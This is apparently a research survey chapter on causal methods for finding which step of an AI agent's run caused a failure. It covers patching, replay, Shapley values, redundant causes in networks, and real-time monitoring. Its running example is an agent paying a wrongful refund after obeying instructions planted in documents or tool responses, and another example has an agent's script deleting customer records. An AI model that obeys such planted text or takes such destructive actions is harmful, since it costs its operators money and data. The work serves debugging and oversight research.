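Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers often claim more than their methods allow. They use three levels that Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, calls association, intervention and counterfactual. Applied to the refund agent, the levels look like this:

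| Evidence | Type of claim | What a developer could say |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refunds | Association | "We can see a refund coming from this layer" |
| Patching a component changes the refund rate over many prompts | Average effect | "Changing this component prevents some refunds on prompts like these" |
| Patching a component in the failed run changes its result | Cause on this occasion | "Changing this component would have prevented this refund" |

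A probe can succeed even if the activation it reads does not cause the refund. The planted instruction might produce both that activation and, by a separate route, the payment. Patching over many prompts rules this out, but averaging the results can hide large differences between prompts, and a component that matters on most of them may have had no effect in the run under investigation.

To test a claim about one run, a developer would return to the failed run, patch the component at a chosen point and let the model continue. The next-token probabilities under the patch can be computed exactly. But the payment comes many random draws later, so the developer must again choose between reusing the original draws and sampling new ones. Sampling new ones gives the probability of the outcome under the patch, which the developer can compare with unpatched rollouts from the same point. Ganguli and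 Moraffah examined only the next token, while the steering experiments followed whole responses but reported averages over many prompts.

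## Which step of an agent's run caused the failure?

Most people who debug an agent can't patch its network. They have a record of the run and want to know which step to fix. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, made this a standard task. It consists of 184 failed runs by systems in which several agents work together, with a label on each run for the responsible agent and the decisive step. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, write the benchmark's definition as

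$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tilde\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}$$

Here $\tilde\tau^{(t)}$ is the run as it would have gone if the agent had acted correctly at step $t$, and $Z$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The decisive step is therefore the earliest one whose correction alone would have turned failure into success.

This is a but-for test that specifies what to put in place of the step. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that the step must have been an error. In the refund run, step 1 was a harmless order lookup. If the agent had instead used that step to write that the customer's message contained a planted instruction and that it would ignore the instruction, the refund would probably not have happened. Without the added condition, the lookup would therefore be the decisive step, because it came first.

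Correcting a step and redrawing it can also lead to different conclusions about the same run, even when both are done properly. If an agent misreads a certain file almost every time, redrawing that step will reproduce the mistake and barely change the outcome probability, although correcting it would have saved the run.

### Reading the transcript

Researchers first gave a language model the transcript and asked it to name the step that caused the failure. According to Shah, the best of these attempts found the exact step only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues later reached 52% on the runs by automatically designed systems and 29% on the runs by hand-built ones. Deng and colleagues' DeFA reached 52.7% on the whole set of runs.

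DeFA first works out which steps used information from which earlier steps. It then lists suspicious steps, traces what each one led to, and has a model choose among them. In one run, an agent had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. It retrieved the right table at step 12, left out *Demon Slayer* when comparing the lists at step 16, and gave the wrong total at step 19. DeFA picked step 16, which matched the label.

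The highest scores come from a newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro* (2026), which has 12,326 failed runs. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the benchmark's makers inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. On 300 of the text runs, DeFA found the exact step 80.3% of the time. But asking the same underlying model for the step after one reading of the transcript scored 69.7% on these runs and 17.9% on Who&When. Most of the gap between 52.7% and 80.3% therefore seems to arise because the newer benchmark is easier.

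Inserted errors can be easy to recognise for reasons unrelated to causation. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-frequency classifier that used the reasoning from only one step at a time. It found the error in all 311 runs by one of the benchmark's agents and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs by another. GPT-4.1, given the whole run, found 58.8% of the errors in the first group. In all but one of those 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the inserted error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning after the error. Models without this training lost at most 9 points, so the result casts less doubt on DeFA, which needs no training.

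A method can also score well by using only a step's position. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step was right 67–96% of the time on their customer-service data. In most of these failures the agent had given up, and the labelling convention marked the point where it did so. When they checked 596 failures by replay, only 66 contained an action that made the customer's goal impossible to reach. In the other 530, the agent could still have succeeded if it had continued.

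*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that many failures have several reasonable explanations, and that models score poorly largely because benchmarks accept only one.

A more basic objection is that none of these methods tests its answer. DeFA has a model consider whether a correction would have saved the run, but nobody makes the correction and runs the agent again. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a label based on a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. They give an example from a safety benchmark in which attackers hide instructions either in the responses of online services or in local files. Service responses carried the attack in 84.9% of the runs that ended in an unsafe action, but they also carried it in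 84.6% of the benchmark's tasks. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data do not show that either location was more dangerous.

### Replacing a step

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar et al., 2026) tests each step of a failed run by changing it. A language model, told that the run failed, suggests three small corrections to the step. The researchers apply each correction and rerun what follows. The step's Causal Responsibility Score is 1 if at least one correction leads to success, and 0 otherwise.

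They report repairing 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) across four sets of tasks. They could rerun the steps only on Python programming tasks, which account for 201 of the repairs. For the other 354, a model predicted what would have happened, so those repairs have the same weakness as a label from a transcript.

Taking the best of three attempts also gives some steps high scores by luck, because the later steps are sampled afresh each time. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of succeeding from a certain point, whatever it does at the next step. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.8^3$, or 49%, so a step that made no difference would score 1 about half the time.

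*ReplayRCA* (2026) tests whether replacing an agent's action at a given step makes the run more likely to succeed. The researchers restore the run to the state before that step and let the agent continue several times from the suggested replacement and several times from its original action, which serves as a placebo. They then compare the success rates. *ReplayRCA* also notes that an effective replacement need not be at the earliest cause, because an agent can sometimes fix an old mistake at a later step.

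*AgenTracer* labels failed runs using replays of this kind and trains a small model on the labels. The model reads transcripts without further replays, and it beat much larger models by up to 18% on Who&When.

### Redrawing a step

The basic test in Shah's tool, Causal Agent Replay, resamples the run from just before a step, so that the agent makes that choice again. The step's effect is the share of rollouts that avoid the failure. The tool can also force a particular action, change a tool's result, edit the context or swap the model.

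If $p_{k-1}$ is the probability of a wrongful refund just before step $k$, redrawing step $k$ averts the refund with probability $1 - p_{k-1}$. In the refund run, this gives:

| Step | Chance that redrawing it averts the refund | Rise in refund probability at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Looks up the order | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2. Writes that it will grant the refund | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 3. Calls the refund tool | 0.15 | 0.15 |
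| 4. Sends a confirmation | 0 | 0 |

Redrawing the lookup at step 1 prevents the refund 90% of the time, even though the lookup had no influence on the refund. Every later step depends on the text before it, so the tool has to redraw those steps too, which gives the agent another chance at the decision in step 2. By this measure, every step before the decision looks as important as the decision itself.

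Shah handles this with a point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In the refund run this is step 3, provided there are enough rollouts to detect its 15% effect. Shah computes the interval with the bootstrap, which repeatedly samples from the rollouts with replacement. With the simplest form of the bootstrap, a 95% interval excludes zero here only if at least four rollouts avert the refund. The chance of that is 5% with 10 rollouts, 35% with 20, and 95% with 50. If fewer than four avert it, the rule selects step 2.

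Running more rollouts can also lead a developer to pick too late a step. Suppose that in 1% of rollouts from step 4, the agent notices its mistake and cancels the payment. A developer who ran 50 rollouts per step would probably pick step 3, while one who ran 1,000 would almost certainly pick step 4. Requiring a minimum effect size as well as a confidence interval would prevent this.

In Shah's demonstration, the rule selects the agent's decision, which is correct if the agent always carries out what it decides. In the invented run, the agent sometimes changes its mind, so the rule selects the tool call. That is the right place for a check, but a different step made the most difference. The right-hand column, where each figure is the difference between one redraw and the next, identifies that step.

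### Sharing responsibility between steps

Some failures happen only when two steps both go wrong, and Shah tested the tool on an artificial system that fails this way. Both steps went wrong in the run under investigation. Shah gives a total effect of 0.91, which implies that each step goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn, since $1 - 0.3^2 = 0.91$.

If we redraw one step and keep the other, the chance of failure falls from 1 to 0.3, so each step has an effect of 0.7. These effects add up to 1.4, which double-counts, because redrawing both steps lowers the chance of failure by only 0.91. If we instead start with both steps redrawn and set one back to its bad value, the chance of failure rises from 0.09 to 0.3. Each step's effect is then 0.21, and together they account for less than half of the 0.91.

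The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how to divide the gains from cooperation, averages over such cases:

1. Start with every step redrawn.
2. Put the steps in some order, and fix them one at a time at what the agent actually did.
3. Record how much each one raises the chance of failure when its turn comes.
4. Repeat for every possible order, and average the rises for each step.

Let $v(S)$ be the chance of failure when the steps in set $S$ are fixed, and let $S_i$ contain the steps that come before step $i$ in a given order. The Shapley value of step $i$ is then

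$$\phi_i = \text{average over all orders of } \big[\,v(S_i \cup \{i\}) - v(S_i)\,\big]$$

In the artificial system, whichever step comes first adds 0.21 and whichever comes second adds 0.70. Each step therefore averages 0.455, and the two averages sum to 0.91. Shah's estimates from simulation were 0.44 and 0.45, and almost zero for a third step that had no influence.

The jumps in outcome probability along a run reflect only one of these orders, the order in which the steps happened. They would assign 0.21 to the first mistake and 0.70 to the second, although both had the same role in the failure. This split may help an overseer decide where to intervene, but it is a poor way to divide responsibility.

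Like Halpern's definition, the Shapley value requires us to fix later steps while changing earlier ones, which can produce contradictory text. In the refund run, redrawing the decision would sometimes give a refusal, but the refund would still happen whenever we fixed the tool call. Only the decision (step 2) and the tool call (step 3) matter, with $v = 0.10$ when both are redrawn, 0.85 when only the decision is fixed, and 1 whenever the tool call is fixed. The Shapley value is 0.375 for the decision and 0.525 for the tool call. The tool call gets more credit because of cases in which the agent refuses the refund and then issues it anyway.

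The calculation also needs many rollouts. There are usually too many orders to try them all, so Shah samples some of them. In a run of 40 steps, even one order requires 41 sets, or 820 rollouts at 20 per set. Shah has tested the accuracy of both methods only on artificial systems where the answer was known.

### Restarting real failures

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted an agent from points throughout real failed runs. The agent used Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, to fix software bugs. The researchers chose 47 failures on tasks the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts, and ran about 331 continuations for each failure. They then asked four language models to read the transcripts and mark the first mistake.

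The four models gave 188 answers about failed runs. They reported no mistake in 26 of these answers and marked a step in the other 162, but the estimated chance of success did not fall at 107 of the marked steps. They picked the step where it fell furthest only 7 times. The two newest models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs.

The real turning points were often unremarkable. In one run, the agent searched for a file at step 6 and worked on the wrong part of the program from then on. Its chance of success fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32. In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop came at or before the agent's first code edit. The models that read the transcripts tended to mark the place where the agent stated its wrong idea in full or acted on it.

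The figure of 7 in 188 may understate the models' accuracy. Shen and colleagues' own procedure found the exact step only 28% of the time when they simulated it on curves with a known answer. The smaller tests at the marked steps used as few as 16 continuations on each side, so they could easily miss a fall of 0.1. A first mistake that the agent makes almost every time would also produce no fall. Restarting the agent at the chosen steps gives stronger evidence. The researchers estimate that restarting at the point where a fresh attempt became clearly better than continuing would raise the success rate from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at the steps the models marked would lower it by 0.03 to 0.08. In 240 real restarts from the measured points, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued.

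Shen and colleagues also calculate each step's share of the responsibility by dividing the fall in the chance of success at that step by the chance at the start. In the refund run, the chance of avoiding the refund starts at 0.90, so the decision gets $0.75/0.90$, or 83%, and the tool call gets 17%. In 30 of the 47 real failures, no step accounted for half of the total fall. A developer can still get a single "decisive" step for such a run, but fixing it will recover less than half of the lost chance of success.

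### Is the restored run the same run?

Rerunning an agent with a change is informative only if the agent restarts from the state it was actually in. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. They replaced the language model with a fixed program so that any difference had to come from the environment. They saved the state at 24 points, restored five copies of each, and let the copies continue.

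The five copies agreed with one another at all 24 points, but they differed from the original run at 9 of those points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The environment uses a sequence of random numbers to determine which tool calls fail, and the saved state did not include the original run's position in that sequence. Every copy started from the beginning of the sequence, so the copies all had the same tool failures, but these often differed from the failures in the original run. When the researchers also saved the position, all the differences disappeared.

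A developer who compares a restored run only with other copies will therefore miss this kind of error. To catch it, the developer has to compare the restored run with the original run, or with a state rebuilt by repeating all the recorded actions. Checking the final result isn't enough either, because the fixed program retried each failed call until it worked, so the result was the same in every case. For the same reason, the experiment does not show that any published verdict is wrong. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that none of the earlier replay methods they examined, including Causal Agent Replay, CausalFlow and *Who&When Pro*, reported how closely its restored runs matched the originals.

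How close the match must be depends on the claim. The developer needs the same random events to make a counterfactual claim about this particular run, but estimating an outcome probability requires only events of the same kind, drawn independently for each rollout. If all 100 rollouts started from the same position in the sequence of random events, they might all meet the same failed tool call, and the developer could mistake that chance failure for an effect of the step.

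Shen and colleagues rebuilt each run by repeating its recorded commands, and compared every output and the list of changed files with the record. They discarded a run at the first mismatch and rebuilt 74% of the runs they tried. The rest printed values that changed from one execution to the next. Discarding mismatched runs makes the remaining results more reliable, but failures that depend on timing or chance are probably the most likely to be discarded. Even when the outputs match, *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) does not infer that a proposed repair would work.

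Before trusting a verdict on the refund run, a developer would need to:

1. Restore everything the agent and its tools can read, including the order database, the clock and the position in any random sequence. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that one environment silently ignored restored database files, because it was still using a copy in memory.
2. Let the restored run continue without any change, and compare it with the original or with an independent rebuild.
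3. Run the agent's original action as a placebo, with as many rollouts as the replacement.
4. Replace the payment system with a realistic imitation. Otherwise, 100 rollouts from step 3 would pay out about 85 real refunds.

A developer may be unable to repeat a run exactly when another company hosts the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to a hosted model. They could compare four pairs of replies, and none matched. On a system they controlled, all 34 calls matched. The sample is small, but a developer using a hosted model can probably only estimate how often a change would prevent the refund, not establish what would have happened in the original run.

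## When do overdetermination and preemption hide the cause?

A developer who changes one thing at a time can miss the cause of a failure, even after restoring the failed run perfectly. Suppose an agent reads two documents before it acts, and each contains a planted instruction to pay a wrongful refund. The developer deletes instruction A, instruction B, or both, and each time estimates the probability that the agent pays the refund. The numbers in this example are invented.

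| Instructions left in place | Probability of a wrongful refund |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.98 |
| B only | 0.96 |
| A only | 0.98 |
| Neither | 0.03 |

Deleting A lowers the probability by 0.02, and deleting B doesn't change it. With 100 rollouts in each condition, the standard error of the first difference is about 0.024, so the developer would probably conclude that neither instruction mattered. Deleting both lowers the probability by 0.95, a difference the developer could detect with only ten rollouts in each condition.

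### Why single removals miss causes

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argued that people who study neural networks make this mistake systematically. Most of them change one component's activation and see whether the output changes, which is a but-for test. Suppose two neurons feed a third, and either one alone raises its activation nearly to the maximum. Switching off just one barely affects the third, so researchers who test them one at a time miss both.

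Mueller considers two objections. The first is that missing a few causes is acceptable in a large network. Mueller replies that networks may duplicate some kinds of feature more than others, in which case the search will miss whole kinds. The same concern applies to planted instructions, because an attacker can easily add copies. The second objection is that effects in a network vary in degree, so even a duplicated cause should have a small effect. But researchers usually keep only the components whose effect exceeds some threshold, so they treat a small effect as no effect.

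Mueller also warns against tracing causes backwards link by link. In an example originally from Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but the boulder did not save the hiker, who would also have survived without it. Philosophers describe this by saying that dependence is not transitive.

An investigator could make this error when reviewing an agent's run. Suppose an agent picks the wrong folder to clean up. Its clean-up tool fails, so it writes a script instead, and the script deletes a customer's records. The deletion depended on the script, and the script depended on the tool's failure. But repairing the tool would not have saved the records, because a working tool would have emptied the same folder.

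Following Halpern, Mueller gives two conditions that together guarantee that the last event in a causal chain depends on the first. The middle event must lie on every route from the first event to the last, and the first event must be able to bring about every value of the middle one. Single neurons and attention heads will rarely meet these conditions, because a network has so many parallel routes.

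Keeping only the events that affect the final outcome when tested directly also loses information. Earlier researchers had mapped how a small model, Pythia 70M, continues numbered lists. They kept only features that affected the output, and one feature that promotes the next item in a list appeared to have no inputs. Mueller instead traced what affected that feature and found a chain from detectors of single numbers, through detectors of number sequences, to detectors of increasing sequences. Someone who wants to know how a decision came about needs local links like these, but has to test separately whether each one affected the outcome.

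### Backups inside networks

The best-known backups are in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". In 2022, researchers who mapped how the model predicts the right name found three heads that copy it to the output and eight others that they called backups.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the backups work. The model's score for the right name normally exceeds its score for the wrong one by 2.57, which makes the right name about 13 times as likely. Removing the three main heads lowers this margin only to 2.29, which still makes the right name about 10 times as likely. The backups' direct contribution to the margin meanwhile rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their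 separate effects.

Gong and colleagues also removed the main heads while holding the backups at their outputs from the normal run. This lowered the margin by 0.57 more than simple removal did, so the main heads' total effect was about 0.85, three times the effect measured by simple removal. Halpern's definition similarly holds Billy's rock at what it actually did.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as ones asking which sport a person plays, and replaced the output of one layer at a time. When they disabled an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading word, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

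McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is the layer that performs the function in the intact network or the layers that compensate for its loss. Halpern's definition supports the first answer if the compensating layers contribute nothing in the intact run. If they already contribute, they may be causes too.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) tested single attention heads on ordinary text in several families of models. It compared how much a head directly added to the score of the correct next word with how much the score fell when the head's output was replaced. If a head adds 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed this self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied widely from word to word. Sometimes the network overcompensated and did better without the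 head. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from a normalising step that rescales all activations, so that when one contribution disappears the others count for more, without any backup component taking over.

### Do backups really step in?

More recent work questions whether the remaining repair involves spare parts either. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. The researchers weakened the signal from these neurons in steps and measured how much each of 81 later components supported the verdict. The support $E_r$ from component $r$ roughly followed a straight line:

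$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 in the normal run, 0 when the signal is neutral and −1 when it favours the opposite verdict. The constant $\text{own}_r$ is the component's support for the verdict when the signal is neutral, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is how strongly that support responds to the signal. The slope was clearly different from zero for 68 of the 81 components. For 52 of these it was negative, so their support for the verdict increased as the signal weakened.

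Ahmad and colleagues found components that respond to the signal all the time, and the ones they examined most closely oppose the verdict in the normal run. The apparent repair is that opposition weakening. A backup component that activated only after a failure would show a flat line followed by a rise. The evidence comes from one kind of question, and from components selected because they promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood.

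If the finding holds more widely, the bottle example is a poor model of these networks, because Billy's rock does nothing unless Suzy's misses. Such components would also be easier to find. Removing one that opposes the outcome makes the outcome more likely, so a search for increases as well as decreases would detect it.

GPT-2 small seems to contain several kinds of backup. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, removed the main heads and measured how each backup's own effect changed. One backup's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31, as we would expect of a part that compensates for the missing heads. Another went from hurting the right answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24, which fits the account of eased opposition. The effects of three more barely changed, so they had already been contributing before the removal.

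*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that as researchers removed ten heads from Pythia-410M one by one, the backup response gradually grew while the heads that suppress copying weakened towards zero.

### How common is this?

Layers partly cancel each other even in an intact model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the activations with what the next layer adds. In five of seven families of open models, neighbouring layers tended to push in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated). This happened on nearly every token, and the paper showed that a layer adjusts its correction to the strength of the layer before it. Removing a layer therefore also changes the next layer's correction, so the measured effect combines the loss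 of the layer with that change.

This shows that compensation is widespread, but it doesn't show how many causes a search would miss. Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect usually add up, so each can still be detected.

The closest evidence since then comes from *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which sorted connections in GPT-2 small into three types. In an AND group, the behaviour needs every connection. In an OR group, any one is enough. In an ADDER group, each contributes separately. Cutting one connection in an OR group had little effect on the output. OR groups mostly joined components that did the same job, as we would expect of duplicates. But one search method found about equal numbers of all three types, while another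 found far more ADDER connections, so the counts are weak evidence of how common duplication is.

I have no comparable figure to offer for agents' prompts or written reasoning, where most investigations of failed runs take place.

### Four patterns

When single changes find no cause, at least four different patterns could be responsible.

| Pattern | Changing one thing | Changing several |
|---|---|---|
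| Duplicated causes | Little or no effect | Removing every copy stops the harm |
| A backup that steps in | Little or no effect | Removing the active cause and the backup stops the harm |
| A switch between routes | Redrawing the switch has no effect | Blocking every route stops the harm |
| Influence spread over many steps | A small effect, easily lost in noise | The effect grows with the number of steps removed |

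The first two rows are almost identical. If two causes are each sufficient, the harm occurs when either or both are present, but not when both are absent. The same is true if one cause is active and the other is only a backup. Removal tests alone can't distinguish these cases, however many rollouts the developer draws. Mueller suggests that removing the active cause reveals it when there is a backup, but this works only if the backup is incomplete, as backups in networks usually are.

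*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* gives an example in which a second sufficient cause would hide discrimination. A bank's system refuses Alice a loan because she is a woman, without checking her credit. Her credit is bad, so if an auditor changes only her sex, the system checks her credit and refuses her anyway. The auditor might conclude that her sex made no difference. A record of whether the system checked her credit would reveal the problem.

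When a choice only switches between two routes to the same outcome, a search over sets of events can identify the wrong cause. For example, an agent might pay by card when it could have used a bank transfer. If we block transfers and also make the agent choose a transfer, no money leaves the account. The pair therefore looks like a cause, even though the choice alone made no difference to whether the money left.

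Spread-out influence is the only one of the four that more rollouts can reveal without removing several things at once. If each of 30 sentences adds 2.3 percentage points and the effects are additive, removing ten of them should lower the probability by about 23 points. With duplicates, the probability would barely fall until the last copy was removed.

### Which instruction did the agent act on?

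Shapley values identify both planted instructions because they include the case in which both are absent. A's value is 0.485, the average of its effect when B is absent (0.95) and when B is present (0.02). B's value is 0.465, the average of 0.93 and 0. The two values add up to 0.95, the whole difference between having both instructions and having neither.

But the agent might have followed A and ignored B, or the reverse, or both instructions might have pushed it towards the same words. The probabilities in the table and the Shapley values would be the same in each case. To find out which happened, the developer needs evidence about how the agent arrived at the refund.

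The order of events may show which instruction caused the refund. If the agent paid before it opened the document containing B, B did not contribute to the refund. If it read both instructions first, but they specify different bank accounts, the account that received the money is good evidence of which one it followed.

If the two instructions were worded identically, the developer could give them different account numbers and run the agent 100 more times. If 90 of the refunds go to the account named in A, the developer should swap the numbers and repeat the test, in case the agent picks that account number regardless of which instruction contains it. If the agent still follows A nine times in ten, it usually follows A, though it may have followed B on the original occasion.

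Blocking the network's attention to one instruction at a time would run into the original problem, because the other instruction could still produce the same output. The developer would have to measure what each instruction contributes while both are active. If both raised the probability of the same word at the same moment, there may be no single instruction that the agent acted on.

### The cost of removing sets

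A developer can catch duplicates by removing things in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The reasoning chains in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences, which gives

$$\frac{144 \times 143}{2} = 10{,}296$$

pairs. At 100 rollouts per pair, testing them all takes about a million rollouts. If we delete both sentences and let the model continue from the place of the later one, the average rollout is about a third of the chain, or 1,400 tokens. The total is about 1.4 billion tokens for one chain, nearly fifty times the cost of scanning its sentences singly. There are also 487,344 sets of three, which would take about 49 million rollouts.

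Ordinary resampling avoids part of this work because it redraws everything after the chosen point. If a model states a harmful plan at sentence 20 and repeats it at sentence 60, redrawing from sentence 20 removes both statements, while redrawing from sentence 60 removes only the second. Resampling doesn't change the prompt, so the developer has to edit out any duplicates there. Prompts often contain few candidates, though, and ten documents make only 45 pairs to test.

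Removing more of a model does not always do more damage, which is a problem for searches that remove large blocks and then narrow down. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of the 26 heads known to handle the name task lowered the margin by 4.75, while replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help while the 26 are working, but push towards the wrong name once the 26 are gone. A search that began with all the heads would therefore underestimate the damage from replacing only the 26.

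### Testing in both directions

A remedy that needs fewer rollouts is to pair each removal with a restoration. In the two-instruction example, the developer starts with neither instruction and adds one at a time. The probability of a refund rises from 0.03 to 0.98 with A alone and to 0.96 with B alone, so two tests find both. For 144 sentences with 100 rollouts per test, removing and restoring each sentence takes 28,800 rollouts, about a thirty-sixth of the number needed to test all pairs.

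Chen and colleagues combined removal and restoration in this way. On three language tasks, cutting the connections found by the combined search damaged the model's performance more than cutting an equal number found by removal alone. This suggests that the combined search had found more of the duplicates.

Restoring a component and corrupting it can have effects of very different sizes. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues restored one of the main name-copying heads by itself, the margin rose by 2.58, the largest effect of any head. Corrupting only that head in a normal run lowered the margin by 0.29, which ranked the head twelfth.

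Some causes don't show up in either test. Suppose an agent pays a refund if at least two of three documents tell it to, and all three do. Removing one document leaves two, so the agent still pays. Adding one document when none are present isn't enough to make it pay. Neither test identifies any of the documents as a cause, although all three contributed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that only an exhaustive search over sets can guarantee a complete answer, and that this is infeasible for large models.

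Restoration is also close to a NESS test, since it checks whether an instruction completes a sufficient set that excludes the other instruction. A and B both pass if we count a 96% chance as sufficient. But B passes even if it was only a backup, unless the set must also include a fact such as "the agent had not already decided to pay when it read B". The test therefore finds candidate causes, but we need the same evidence about the route as before to rule any out.

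### Starting from a known cause

If the developer already knows one cause, they can remove it and retest everything else. Once A is gone, deleting B lowers the probability from 0.96 to 0.03. This takes one extra round of single tests instead of a search over all pairs.

Gong and colleagues use the same idea to find backups in networks. They measure how much the effect of removing each head grows once the main heads are gone:

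$$\text{growth}(u) = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ without } S \;-\; \text{effect of removing } u \text{ with } S$$

$S$ is the set of known main heads and $u$ is a candidate backup. Measurements on the intact network can provably fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component, whereas growth does distinguish them. In GPT-2 small, ranking heads by growth placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking from the intact network. Removing sets of three other heads that did similar damage lowered the figure to about 40%, so the result depended on removing the heads in $S$.

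The method's results are weaker outside this well-studied example. Across 12 tests on several behaviours, growth agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also needs a starting point, and with exact duplicates every first test may be negative.

### Removing an idea everywhere

When the same idea keeps returning in different words, the developer can remove the idea instead of particular sentences. The resilience test redraws the text until the idea stays out. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a similar problem inside a network with an unusual design. Switching off any one unit that carried a feature barely changed the predictions, because training had spread the feature over many units. The paper recommends removing the feature from all of them at once.

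The number of rollouts needed depends on how often the idea returns. If it comes back in 80% of rollouts, the developer needs about 500 to obtain 100 without it. The developer also has to know which ideas to look for. For example, an agent might justify a refund first by saying that a manager approved it and later by saying that the customer is a special case, so excluding only the first reason would leave the second in place.

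Adding intermediate variables, as in the bottle case, requires fewer rollouts but more judgement. Such a variable might record which document an agent had open when it made a decision, or which account it paid. The logs may already contain these facts. If not, the developer has to guess in advance which details will distinguish one route from another.

### Is it enough to stop the harm?

I think a developer who only wants to prevent a known failure from recurring has little need to determine which instruction the agent followed. Deleting both instructions lowers the probability of a refund to 0.03 in either case. It also tests for a third instruction that could cause the refund, because such an instruction would have kept the probability high.

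In one of Chen and colleagues' AND groups, the developer only has to remove one condition, whichever is easiest, but in an OR group the developer has to remove all of them. It may be easier to block a step that every route shares, such as the call to the refund tool.

The reply is weaker when the set is larger than necessary. Deleting both documents would stop the refund too, but the agent may need the rest of their contents to do its job. To find a smaller set, the developer has to put pieces back and test again, which brings back some of the work of searching.

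Deleting A and B also may not help prevent the next attack. Suppose the agent obeyed A because A claimed to come from a manager. A new document that makes the same claim could still work, but teaching the agent to verify such claims might prevent that. To find this weakness, the developer has to learn what made the instructions effective, for example by removing the claim and leaving the request.

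Identifying the set also doesn't settle who should be held responsible for the loss if two different people planted the instructions. Even with both instructions removed, the agent still pays a wrongful refund in 3% of runs, so something else must be causing those.

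## Can monitoring be concentrated on the decisive points?

If a few steps determine how a run ends, a reviewer who studied only those steps could oversee many more runs on the same budget. But resampling finds the decisive steps only after the run is over, and a monitor has to choose which steps to check while the agent is working.

A developer could in principle resample during the run, since the outcome probability at any point depends only on the text so far. If the software pauses the agent after each of 100 steps and draws 20 rollouts to the end, the average rollout is about half as long as the run, so the monitoring uses as much compute as 1,000 extra runs. The developer would also need simulated tools for the rollouts, and 20 rollouts would usually miss a 1% chance of harm. A live monitor therefore needs a way to tell which steps matter using less compute.

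### Probes for importance

*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, an ICML 2026 paper, looks for that sign in the network's activations. It describes small probes that predict how important a sentence is, using many orders of magnitude less compute than resampling, and suggests real-time monitoring as one use. It also argues that importance scores must reflect something real in the model's computation, because a probe can predict them. A probe could not predict random noise in the rollouts, but it could learn a systematic bias in the scores, such as one introduced by how researchers measure sentence similarity.

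Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, trained probes of this kind on five open models that were solving mathematics problems:

1. They took chains of thought that ended correctly, on problems the models rarely solved without reasoning.
2. They discarded the steps that had little influence on the answer, according to a calculation inside the network.
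3. They tried deleting the remaining steps one at a time. A deletion stood if the model, when made to answer from what was left, was still right in at least four of five attempts. What was left also had to be text the model might plausibly have written.
4. They labelled the steps that survived as important and the steps discarded at the start as removable, then trained a probe to tell the two apart.

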